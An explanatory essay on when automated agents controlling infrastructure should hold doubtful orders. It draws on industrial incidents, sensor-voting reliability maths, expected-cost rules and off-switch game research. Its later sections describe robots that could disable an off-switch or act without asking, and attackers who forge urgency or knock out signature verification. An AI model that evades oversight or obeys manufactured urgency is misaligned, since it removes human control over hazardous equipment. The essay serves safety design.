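The clock starts with the physical deviation, which may be well before anyone asks for permission.

Process safety times vary enormously. If an operator's hand reaches into a machine press at 2 metres per second and the die is 30 centimetres beyond the light beam that detects the hand, the press has 0.15 seconds to stop.

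A power grid may have a second or two to respond when a large power station drops out. The remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses a tenth of its supply, and its generators store enough rotational energy to run it for four seconds. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 4), or about 0.6 hertz per second. Unless fast reserves respond, it reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds, and around that level many European grids start disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

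A chemical reactor often leaves minutes to respond after cooling fails, but fewer than the initial warming rate suggests. Suppose the mixture warms by 1 degree a minute at first, and this rate doubles with every 10-degree rise, as a common rule of thumb assumes. The first 30 degrees then take less than 13 minutes, instead of the half hour they would take at a steady rate, and the next 30 degrees take less than two minutes.

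A water network with a full reservoir may have hours before a stop causes harm, but a burst main or pressure surge leaves far less time.

Even a prompt telephone call takes a minute or two, which is too long for the press and the grid. In those cases, someone has to decide in advance what the machine is authorized to do alone. In the reactor example, if a supervisor answers after ten minutes, the remedy has less than three minutes to work. Only the reservoir leaves much time to check whether an order is genuine.

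### A reservoir with two deadlines

Suppose the water company's hilltop reservoir holds 4,500 cubic metres when the doubtful order to stop the pumps arrives. Its capacity is 6,000, and 2,000 must stay in reserve for fighting fires. The town uses 500 an hour.

If the pumps stop, the town uses up the 2,500 cubic metres above the fire reserve in 5 hours. If the agent holds the order and the pumps keep running at their last setting of 750 cubic metres an hour, the reservoir gains 250 an hour. It has room for 1,500 more, so it overflows in 6 hours.

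Missing the two deadlines causes different kinds of harm. Overflow wastes water and may damage the hillside. Drawing the reservoir below its fire reserve does no damage unless a fire breaks out, but the reservoir is empty four hours later. Both deadlines change with demand.

| Pumps | Demand (m³ an hour) | Net change (m³ an hour) | Limit | Time to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 500 | −500 | Fire reserve | 5 hours |
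| Frozen at 750 | 500 | +250 | Overflow | 6 hours |
| Off | 900 | −900 | Fire reserve | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Frozen at 750 | 200 | +550 | Overflow | 2 hours 44 minutes |

A hold that begins shortly before the morning peak, or in the quietest part of the night, may therefore leave about half the time that average demand suggests. The company must also subtract the time a crew needs to restart the pumps or shut them down by hand. Operators can extend either deadline, for instance by running fewer pumps.

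These figures assume that the water is clean. If the order was genuine and the laboratory had found contamination at the intake, the pumps, frozen at their current rate, would add 750 cubic metres of contaminated water every hour. With thorough mixing, it would make up about 15 percent of the reservoir after one hour and 27 percent after two. Contaminated water would reach the taps long before the sixth hour, so the overflow deadline would hardly matter. A default setting has a separate deadline for each hazard, and the company has to act by the earliest one that might apply.

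### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have long had to specify what happens to the power when a machine stops. IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), is an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines and the usual reference for the three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them.

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) immediately. The machine then coasts to rest without control.
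- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, and cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

A Category 0 stop can be less safe than it seems, because a heavy saw blade without power can spin for a long time, whereas a powered drive can brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from one of its product manuals, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while the machine coasts. Cutting power can also release a load, as when a crane's electromagnet drops the steel it is carrying.

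The categories also differ in what they permit afterwards. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains that under NFPA 79, an American standard with the same three categories, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in danger but restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. The restriction makes sense because a machine that still has power can move again if its controller malfunctions.

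An AI agent's hold usually resembles a category 2 stop, because the equipment has power, the controller is running and only the next command is on hold. This is convenient when a supervisor is just slow to answer. But if the agent's doubt arose because someone may have broken into the control system, the controller holding the machine in place may also be compromised. A category 1 stop is then better, provided the process can tolerate losing power.

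### Shutting down a process plant in order

A chemical plant may contain hundreds of actuators, and the order they stop in matters as much as how each one stops. Perez points out that stopping such a plant abruptly can cause the release of material that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. US rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals require written procedures stating when an emergency shutdown is necessary and which qualified operators are responsible for it.

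For a reactor whose contents give off heat, a simplified sequence might be:

1. Stop feeding the ingredient that drives the reaction.
2. Keep the cooling water and the stirrer running until the mixture has used up that ingredient.
3. Lower the temperature and pressure, sending any vented gas to a flare or scrubber that makes it less harmful.
4. Close the valves that isolate the vessel.
5. Turn off the stirrer and the cooling pumps.

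Cutting power to everything at once would stop both the feed and the cooling while unreacted material was still in the vessel. For this reason, plants often have backup cooling or a chemical that operators can inject to stop the reaction.

A permission gate that checks each command separately could interrupt the sequence anywhere. A hold just after step 1 does little harm because the cooling and stirring continue. A hold during start-up is riskier. If an agent has opened the feed and the gate then holds its next command, to increase the cooling, the vessel heats up during the hold. The gate's rules need to group such commands so that the agent gets permission for both or for neither.

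### Triton: a stop that exposed an intrusion

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their malware, later named Triton, was meant to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely, according to a 2022 FBI notice. To do this, it altered the firmware (built-in software) in the safety controllers' memory. The United States has since indicted an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack.

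The intrusion caused two shutdowns. The first involved one controller and came on a Saturday evening in June, when only a skeleton crew was on duty. CyberScoop, citing the investigator Gutmanis, reports that the plant commissioned a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis. The inquiry attributed the shutdown to a malfunction, and the plant resumed normal operation with the attackers still inside its network.

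The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August and involved six controllers. Two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. That account describes the trip as a last effort to prevent a gas release and explosion. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes it more specifically to a failed check on the controllers' code, after which the safety system began a safe shutdown. FireEye, the security firm that first reported on the malware, also wrote that some controllers had entered a failed safe state, according to CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The controllers probably stopped a process that was running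 normally because they could no longer verify their own code.

This is closer to a doubt about authority than to an ordinary process fault, and stopping was the right response. A refinery unit can shut down and wait, whereas running it with a sabotaged safety system could have been disastrous. Each outage lasted about a week, and the plant lost a good deal of production.

Identifying the attack took an investigation as well as a stop. After the August shutdown, Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, a major shareholder. E&E News describes a "state of panic" in which nobody could rule out a malicious insider until the team found the malware's files. The June stop cost about as much but revealed nothing, because nobody looked for an intruder. The plant was also lucky, since more careful attackers might have disabled the protection without causing a stop. Chemical Processing's *What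 Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* concludes that these attackers tripped the plant by accident while trying to reconfigure the safety system.

### Fukushima Unit 1: a stop that removed the cooling

When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant at about 14:46, the three operating reactors shut down automatically. That ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. According to the American Nuclear Society, a backup system in reactors of this general type must supply 90 to 180 cubic metres of water an hour, depending on the reactor's power, to replace what the heat boils away.

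Unit 1 had two isolation condensers for this situation. In each, steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of cold water, condenses and flows back. The circulation needs no pump once the valves are open, and the tank holds enough water for six to eight hours of cooling.

A Japanese government committee reconstructed what happened next in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. Both condensers started automatically at about 14:52. Eleven minutes later, the operators stopped them because the reactor seemed to be cooling faster than the permitted 55 degrees an hour. They then used only condenser A, opening and closing one of its valves to control the pressure.

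The tsunami flooded the electrical supplies, and Unit 1 lost all its AC power at about 15:37. It also lost the DC power that ran its instruments and control circuits. One of those circuits was meant to detect a broken condenser pipe, which could release radioactive steam. If it detected a break, it closed the condenser's four valves. Its designers had made it fail-safe, so it also closed the valves if it lost power.

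The committee presumed that this happened when the water reached the circuit. The valves needed 20 to 30 seconds to close, and some may have stopped partway when their motors lost power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) later estimated that they had closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Closed valves would have been a safe state for a reactor with a broken pipe, but the pipes at Unit 1 were almost certainly intact, and closing the valves cut off cooling that the reactor badly needed.

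From the pressure readings, the committee inferred that the operators had closed condenser A's control valve as part of normal use before the power failed. The fail-safe circuit then shut the other valves, which made the cooling much harder to restore. At about 18:18 some indicator lamps came back on, and the operators reopened the two valves outside the reactor's containment, but they could not check the two inside. In October, condenser A's tank was still about 65 percent full although nobody had refilled it, so the condenser had probably removed very little heat.

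By 18:18 it may already have been too late. At 17:15, engineers on site calculated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel in about an hour. The committee thought it highly possible that the fuel was exposed by 17:50, when operators found raised radiation at the reactor building. On either estimate, the process safety time after the loss of cooling was less than three hours.

The people in charge spent much of that time without knowing that the valves had probably closed. Nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before the earthquake, and at first nobody there or in the two emergency centres realised that a loss of power would shut it off. The site superintendent thought it was still cooling the reactor. The emergency procedures relied on working instruments, and the plant had no spare batteries ready to power them. The tsunami would have put Unit 1 in grave danger even if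 the valves had stayed open. But the automatic closure took away a cooling system that needed no pump, and because the operators did not know about it, they lost time they could have spent getting water into the reactor another way.

### Lac-Mégantic: a stop that released the brakes

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer applied seven hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes, shut down four of the five engines, and left for a hotel. The lead engine was smoking but stayed running to supply air to the brakes.

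At 23:40 someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters shut off the engine's fuel, which put the fire out, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. The railway sent a track foreman who had no experience operating locomotives. Nobody started another engine before everyone left.

Air brake systems always leak a little, and no engine was running to replace the lost air. The board calculated the forces on the train in pounds.

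| | Locomotive air brakes | Hand brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes at full pressure | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| When the train began to roll | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

The train started to move at 00:58, an hour after the engine stopped. It ran about seven miles downhill, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The oil caught fire, and 47 people died.

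The board found that either of two kinds of automatic braking would probably have held the train, but neither came on. A train's automatic brakes apply when air pressure in the brake pipe drops quickly. The pressure was falling by about 1 pound per square inch a minute, and the valves needed about 3. The lead locomotive also had a safety control that should have applied the brakes when the firefighters switched off the breakers, but a previous owner had wired it directly to the battery, so it stayed powered and didn't apply them.

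Shutting down the engine cut off the air supply, so the air brakes gradually lost their force. But the shutdown was a reasonable response to a fire, and the firefighters had followed the railway's instructions. The deeper fault was that the train relied on a running engine to hold it in place. The hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force, and the engineer had missed the shortfall because he tested them with the locomotive air brakes still on. The board concluded that, given how he had stopped the train, 15 to 20 hand brakes would have been necessary. It listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor training, the railway's weak safety culture and inadequate government oversight.

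The firefighters at Nantes had the authority to stop the engine, and they told the railway's traffic controller about the train's condition. The controller knew that no engine was running but assumed that the hand brakes were sufficient. The railway did not call an engineer back, partly because of mandatory rest rules and partly because doing so would have delayed the morning departure. A permission gate would probably have approved the shutdown, unless its rules recorded that this engine was also holding the train in place.

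### Which stops are safe, and for how long

A stop is safe indefinitely when the equipment can stay where it is without power, air, cooling or attention, and nobody urgently needs its output. An empty conveyor belt usually qualifies, as does a train on a slope if its hand brakes alone can hold it.

Many stops are safe only for a time, because a store of something covers the gap. The store may be water in a tank, air in a brake cylinder or charge in a battery. If the loss is steady, the time available is

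T = M ÷ r

where M is the margin between the present level and the dangerous one, and r is the net rate of loss. The estimate is too generous if the loss speeds up, as it does in an overheating reactor. It can also mislead when nobody has measured the rate. In the board's tests after Lac-Mégantic, the brakes on a similar train took 95 minutes to fall to the pressure at which the real one had rolled, and the accident locomotives themselves took 66. On the night it took 60. An engineer setting the limit for a hold should therefore use the shortest credible time and leave room for the corrective action.

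A stop is immediately dangerous when the machine is actively containing a hazard and there is no reserve to contain it after the machine stops. Examples include cutting the cooling to a mixture close to thermal runaway and switching off an electromagnet that is holding up a load. Stopping too fast can be just as dangerous, as when a valve on a long water main slams shut. In these situations, the machine should finish its current step or keep the protective function running until it can wait safely.

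## Weighing false stops, missed stops and delay

A hold can keep the equipment safe and still do more harm than the mistake it guards against. Safety engineers have worked for decades on a simpler version of this problem, in which a safety system shuts down a process based on sensor readings that may be wrong. They calculate how often the system will stop the process unnecessarily and how often it will fail to stop it when it should.

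### Voting among sensors

Suppose a pressure sensor shuts off a boiler's burner when the steam pressure gets too high. The sensor may stick at a normal reading and cause a missed stop, in which the burner keeps firing during a real overpressure. It may also jump to a high reading when nothing is wrong and cause a false stop.

A stuck sensor looks like a working one until someone tests it or the pressure rises. Let λ be the yearly rate of these hidden failures and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the probability that the sensor has stuck by time t after a test is about λt. This probability climbs from zero to λT by the next test, so it averages λT/2. A sensor that jumps to a high reading stops the burner, which exposes the fault. Let s be the yearly rate of those failures and R the repair time.

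With more sensors, designers can choose how many must agree before the burner trips.

- In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trip the burner. A stop is missed only if both have stuck, which has probability (λt)² at time t. The average of t² between 0 and T is T²/3, so the result is (λT)²/3. But either sensor can also cause a false stop, so false stops occur at the rate 2s.
- In two-out-of-two voting, both sensors must agree. One stuck sensor is enough to prevent a trip, so the probability is about 2λt and averages λT. For a false stop, one sensor must jump (rate 2s) and the other must follow before a technician repairs the first (probability sR), which gives 2s²R.
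- In two-out-of-three voting, any two sensors can trip the burner. Three different pairs could stick, so the probability is 3(λt)² and averages (λT)². The first false reading comes at the rate 3s, and one of the other two sensors follows during the repair with probability 2sR, which gives 6s²R.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) derives the missed-stop formulas, and *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) derives the false-stop formulas. The table below uses λ = 0.01 per year, T = 1 year, s = 0.05 per year and R = 72 hours (0.0082 years).

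| Design | Probability of a missed stop | Value | False stops a year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.005 | s | 0.05 |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.000033 | 2s | 0.1 |
| Two out of two | λT | 0.01 | 2s²R | 0.000041 |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.0001 | 6s²R | 0.00012 |

A single sensor misses one real overpressure in 200 and stops the boiler unnecessarily once every 20 years. One-out-of-two voting misses only one in 30,000 but doubles the false stops. Two-out-of-two voting almost eliminates false stops but misses one overpressure in 100. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both missed overpressures and false stops low, but requires a third sensor.

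Hidden failures also last a long time. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that when a test finds a two-out-of-three group unable to trip, the group has been in that state for an average of one third of the test interval. With yearly tests, that is four months without protection.

### When sensors fail together

Two-out-of-two voting appears to give one false stop in 24,000 years, which no real boiler would achieve. The formulas assume that the sensors fail independently, but one technician may miscalibrate all of them on the same afternoon, or frost may block the pipe they share. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The usual model assigns a fraction β of each sensor's failures to causes that disable the whole group at once. For two-out-of-three voting, the probability of a missed stop becomes

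((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

and the rate of false stops becomes

6(1 − β)²s²R + βs

With β at 5 percent, the redundant designs look quite different.

| Design | Probability of a missed stop | Share from common causes | False stops a year | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.00028 | 89% | 0.1 | – |
| Two out of two | 0.01 | – | 0.0025 | 99% |
| Two out of three | 0.00034 | 73% | 0.0026 | 96% |

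The dashes mark cases where one faulty sensor is enough to cause the error, so shared causes add nothing. In all other cases, shared causes account for most of the errors. A fourth identical sensor would help little, but a different type of sensor on its own pipe, calibrated by another technician, could help a good deal.

Even 5 percent is probably too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values from 11 percent for pressure relief valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. For sensors that measure pressure, level, temperature or flow, Hauge and colleagues suggest 15 percent. At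 that value, two-out-of-three voting misses 0.00082 of real overpressures, which makes it about six times better than one sensor, compared with 50 times better in the first table.

Voting works for permission checks too, but the error rates are much higher. Suppose an operator runs several independent checks, each about as accurate as the safeguard Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested. Each check would then miss 10 percent of bad orders and flag 15 percent of good ones.

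| Who must object for a hold | Bad orders that get through | Good orders held |
|---|---|---|
| The only check | 10% | 15% |
| Either of two | 1% | 28% |
| Both of two | 19% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 6% |

These figures hold only if the checks are independent. Three copies of one language model are not, because wording that causes an error in one copy will probably cause the same error in the others. A signature check, a sensor reading and a phone call to a second supervisor share fewer weaknesses.

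### What a false stop costs

The general safety standard IEC 61508 classes false stops as safe failures, which can make them sound harmless, but OREDA, the oil industry's project for collecting reliability data, counts them as critical because they interrupt production (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*). A false stop can also put stress on equipment and create hazards while operators restore the process (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*).

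Engineers can take failure rates for individual devices from field records. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws mainly on 54 oil and gas facilities, with more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface alone.

Some of the best public figures for whole protection systems come from the North American grid, where regional reliability bodies track the misoperation rate. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines this rate as misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations, and notes that a misoperation can make a disturbance significantly worse. In the western grid, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, or 4.3 percent. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, reports a rate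 of nearly 6 percent for the MRO region in 2024, its lowest in six years. Engineers cannot use these figures as values of s, because they include failures to trip as well as false trips and are rates per operation. The figures show that misoperations are common even in a mature and closely regulated system.

A false stop also leads to a restart, which is often more dangerous than steady running. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry guide's finding that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The guide relied on loss data from 1992, so the exact ratio may have changed. The board also cites a 2010 study that found half of process safety incidents at refineries happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. CSB (2005) reports that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated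 since 1998 happened while operators were starting up continuous processes. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

Equipment can become dangerous while it stands idle, too. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after operators had shut it down, injuring three workers. According to the CSB, the staff believed the column was isolated and on standby, but 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical remained inside, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating it. An agent's hold could create the same danger if everyone assumes that paused equipment needs no monitoring.

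False stops can also weaken protection indirectly. Ye warns that operators who no longer trust a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. The two-out-of-three system's 0.00034 probability of a missed stop is equivalent to about three hours a year without protection, so bypassing the system for another three hours doubles the risk. If a permission gate repeatedly holds good orders, operators will be tempted to switch it off too.

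Suppose a real overpressure occurs once in ten years, a missed stop costs $50 million and a false stop costs $1 million, including the risks of restarting. With 5 percent common-cause failures, the expected annual loss is about $75,000 for one sensor, $101,000 for one-out-of-two voting, $53,000 for two-out-of-two and $4,300 for two-out-of-three. One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest real emergencies but is the most expensive because it stops the boiler so often. Engineers consider more than expected cost. Ye treats safety as the primary objective and a low false-stop rate as an additional one, so a strict safety target could rule out two-out-of-two voting even where it saves money.

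### A rule for doubtful orders

An agent with a doubtful order can make two kinds of error, and it also has to consider the harm that delay can cause. Suppose an agent at a substation receives an order to disconnect a transformer that supplies an industrial district, and the order's signature fails verification. If the order is forged, obeying it will black out the district. If it is genuine, the transformer may be overheating, and waiting could ruin it.

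Let p be the probability that the order is illegitimate, H the harm of executing an illegitimate order, and C(t) the cost of delaying a legitimate one by time t. Assume for now that someone reliable will answer at time t. Obeying at once then costs pH on average. Holding costs (1 − p)C(t), because the person who answers will reject a forged order, and a genuine one goes ahead late. The agent should hold if

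pH > (1 − p)C(t)

Let p be 1 percent. It can be this low even for an order with a bad signature, because most orders that fail the signature check are genuine. Suppose 10 orders in a million are forged and all of them fail the check, while 1,000 genuine orders fail because of expired certificates or garbled messages. Then 10 of the 1,010 failures, or about 1 percent, are forgeries.

With H at 50 million dollars, the expected harm of obeying, pH, is 500,000 dollars. Holding has the same expected cost when the cost of delay, C(t), is 500,000 ÷ 0.99, or about 505,000 dollars. If a ten-minute delay costs 20,000 dollars, the expected cost of holding is 19,800 dollars, so the hold is clearly worthwhile. If a two-hour delay costs 2 million dollars, the expected cost of holding is 1.98 million dollars, almost four times the expected harm of obeying.

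The two-hour delay is 12 times as long as the ten-minute one but costs 100 times as much, because a transformer can tolerate some overheating before its insulation starts to fail. Delay costs often stay low while a reserve or margin lasts, then climb steeply as the process safety time runs out, so an average cost per hour would be misleading.

A two-hour hold may fail the test while a shorter one passes. The agent could wait ten minutes while it tries to reach a second supervisor, and obey the order if nobody answers. If q is the probability of an answer within that time, the hold is worthwhile when

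q × pH > (1 − p)C(t)

Here q only has to exceed 4 percent. After ten minutes of silence the agent must decide again, counting only the costs still to come, because it cannot recover the 20,000 dollars already lost. It should also revise p. One unanswered call at three in the morning is weak evidence of an attack, but an attack is more likely if every supervisor's phone has gone dead.

The agent may also be able to make waiting less risky. If it can move half the district's load to another transformer, the suspect one heats up more slowly, and a longer hold becomes acceptable.

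### The off-switch game

The calculation so far is from the owner's point of view. AI safety researchers have also asked whether an AI system that serves a person's interests would choose to wait for that person's approval.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to get the best outcome for the human, so both receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

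A rational human allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without asking, the robot can get the average of U by acting, or zero by switching itself off. The advantage of asking is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Δ can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

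Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot asks first, the human blocks the bad case and the value is 9, so asking adds 5.

That result assumes that asking causes no loss. If the loss from waiting is 3, the robot still gains 2 by asking, but if it is 6, the robot ends up 1 worse off. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when the loss from delay is less than 5. This matches the hold rule, where pH is 0.1 × 50 = 5, except that the game counts the delay whether or not the order is legitimate. The hold rule counts it only when the order is legitimate, which raises the limit to 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6.

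*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines three assumptions: that asking the human takes no time or effort, that the game lasts one round, and that the human is rational. In practice, a person has to spend time and attention on each question, and the robot has to wait. A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be nearly useless, so a robot that takes the delay and the demands on the person into account will sometimes act without asking.

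Freedman and Gleave also show why the human needs a way to say "wait". In a game of many rounds, a robot that must switch off whenever the human rejects a proposal loses every later chance to be useful, so it has a reason to ignore the instruction. If the human can instead reject one action and leave the robot running, a shutdown order means that nothing else the robot might do is worthwhile either, and it no longer has that reason to ignore the order. A hold on one class of actions gives an operator that middle option.

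A machine can lose more by waiting when other machines are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether agents that defer to humans individually still do so in a group. If two agents each expect the other to act without asking, both may stop asking because waiting could lose them an advantage.

In this model, the robot's deference also depends on its uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the finding that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for humans of limited rationality: the robot leaves its off-switch working only if it is uncertain. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), uncertainty alone may not be enough, because a robot that can get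 the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. This is another reason to put the hold in a gate that the agent cannot change.

### When nobody knows the probability

A practical objection to the hold rule is that nobody knows p. Few forged orders have been recorded, and past attacks are little help in predicting the next one.

The operator can often manage without an exact figure by working out how large p would have to be. Rearranging the rule shows that a hold pays when

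p > C(t) ÷ (C(t) + H)

The threshold for the ten-minute hold is 0.04 percent, or one forged order in 2,500. An engineer who believes p is between 0.1 and 5 percent can approve this hold without narrowing the range. The threshold for the two-hour hold is 3.8 percent, which falls inside that range, so the decision depends on where in the range p lies. In that case, the operator might be better off paying for a faster answer than for a better estimate.

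H and C(t) are uncertain as well, but engineers can at least estimate them from repair bills, past outages and models of the equipment.

### Irreversible harm

The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50 million as no worse than a certain loss of $500,000. A company that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one, and no payment can bring back someone who has died. This seems to support a simple ban on irreversible actions while authority is in doubt.

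A ban works well when waiting keeps every option open, but a hold can also do irreversible harm. At Fukushima Unit 1, every hour without cooling brought the fuel closer to exposure. In the substation example, counting the blackout at three times its dollar cost would raise the break-even point to about 1.5 million dollars, and a two-hour hold at 2 million would still cost too much. Giving extra weight to irreversible harm is reasonable, but the operator has to apply it to harm from holding as well as harm from acting.

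For the worst outcomes, such as deaths, it makes sense for the operator to start as safety engineers do, by setting a maximum acceptable probability. The operator can apply that limit to both obeying and waiting, then choose between the remaining options by comparing their expected losses.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The rule also depended on a reliable answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, because the child could not tell when to use it.

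Adult supervisors do better but still make mistakes. In the example with +10 and −50, suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e for either kind of action. Before any loss from delay, the advantage of asking falls from 5 to 5 − 14e, and it disappears when the human is wrong 36 percent of the time. If waiting subtracts another 2, the advantage disappears at 21 percent.

For the hold rule, let d be the share of illegitimate orders that the reviewer catches, f the share of legitimate orders that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and L the cost of such a refusal. A hold is then worthwhile if

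d × pH > (1 − p)[(1 − f)C(t) + fL]

Suppose the reviewer at the substation catches 80 percent of forged orders and wrongly refuses 5 percent of genuine ones, and each wrongful refusal costs 5 million dollars. A ten-minute hold then prevents an expected loss of 400,000 dollars and has an expected cost of about 266,000. The hold is still worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin. If the reviewer refuses 10 percent of genuine orders, the expected cost rises to about 513,000 dollars, which exceeds the loss prevented. In both cases, the wrongful refusals cost far more than the delay.

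Reviewers may also lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person can observe whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can observe which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

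| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which has an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The old code can do little harm, and asking about it leads a person with version 1.0 to refuse something useful. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the better-informed side can safely decide alone. The effects of partial improvements are less predictable, and in some cases the machine's best policy is to defer less often when the human has more information.

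Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers a reviewer who trusts the machine too much. A warehouse robot plans a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. A safe grab has a payoff of 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot expects the operator to approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

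The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, because the operator can then treat any question as a warning. Questions from an agent that asks about everything cannot serve this purpose. At the substation, the agent should send its reasons with the question, such as a failed signature and a normal temperature, so that the supervisor does not have to guess why it is asking.

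### Harm to people outside the company

The company that programs the agent may not bear most of the harm. Suppose the blackout would cost the district 50 million dollars, but the company would pay only 1 million of that. The company's own pH is then 10,000 dollars, which is less than the 19,800 dollars the company expects to lose by holding for ten minutes. The company would therefore have the agent obey at once, although the district would want the agent to wait.

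The bias can also produce too many holds. Suppose the doubtful order is to reconnect a district after an outage, with the same p and H. A two-hour delay costs customers $2 million but costs the company only $5,000 in unsold electricity. The company would hold, although reconnecting would be better for everyone combined.

One remedy is to include everyone's losses in H and C(t) and have someone outside the company check the figures. Even if the total is correct, the losses can be unfairly distributed, for instance if a few patients who depend on medical equipment at home bear most of the losses from delay. Separate limits for hospitals and vulnerable customers would protect them better than a larger total.

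### Manufactured doubt and urgency

Attackers may change their behaviour once they know the hold rule, unlike a pressure sensor, which behaves the same after engineers publish the voting scheme.

Sending forged orders achieves little against a well-designed hold, because suspending a forged order costs almost nothing. Attackers can do more damage by casting doubt on genuine orders. If they disable the server that verifies signatures, every genuine order fails the check and is held. If each hold costs 20,000 dollars, holding 50 genuine orders a day would cost a million dollars a day.

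The agent could reason that signatures provide no evidence while the server is down, and assume the ordinary rate of 10 forgeries per million orders. Break-even would then fall to about 500 dollars, and the agent would obey almost every order. But an attacker may have disabled the server to cause this, with a forged order ready to send. The agent cannot tell which attack it faces, if any.

A second way to verify orders makes both attacks harder if it uses a separate server and network. The operator can also let low-harm orders through on weaker evidence and reserve holds for actions such as disconnecting the transformer. Another safeguard is a daily limit on the total disruption from holds. When the agent reaches that limit, local staff should take over the decisions. If the agent instead began to obey unverified orders, an attacker could get them through by using up the limit first.

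Attackers can also use urgency to prevent a hold. An attacker might claim in a forged order that the transformer will catch fire in five minutes. If the agent takes C(t) from the message, the attacker can make it obey by claiming any loss above 505,000 dollars.

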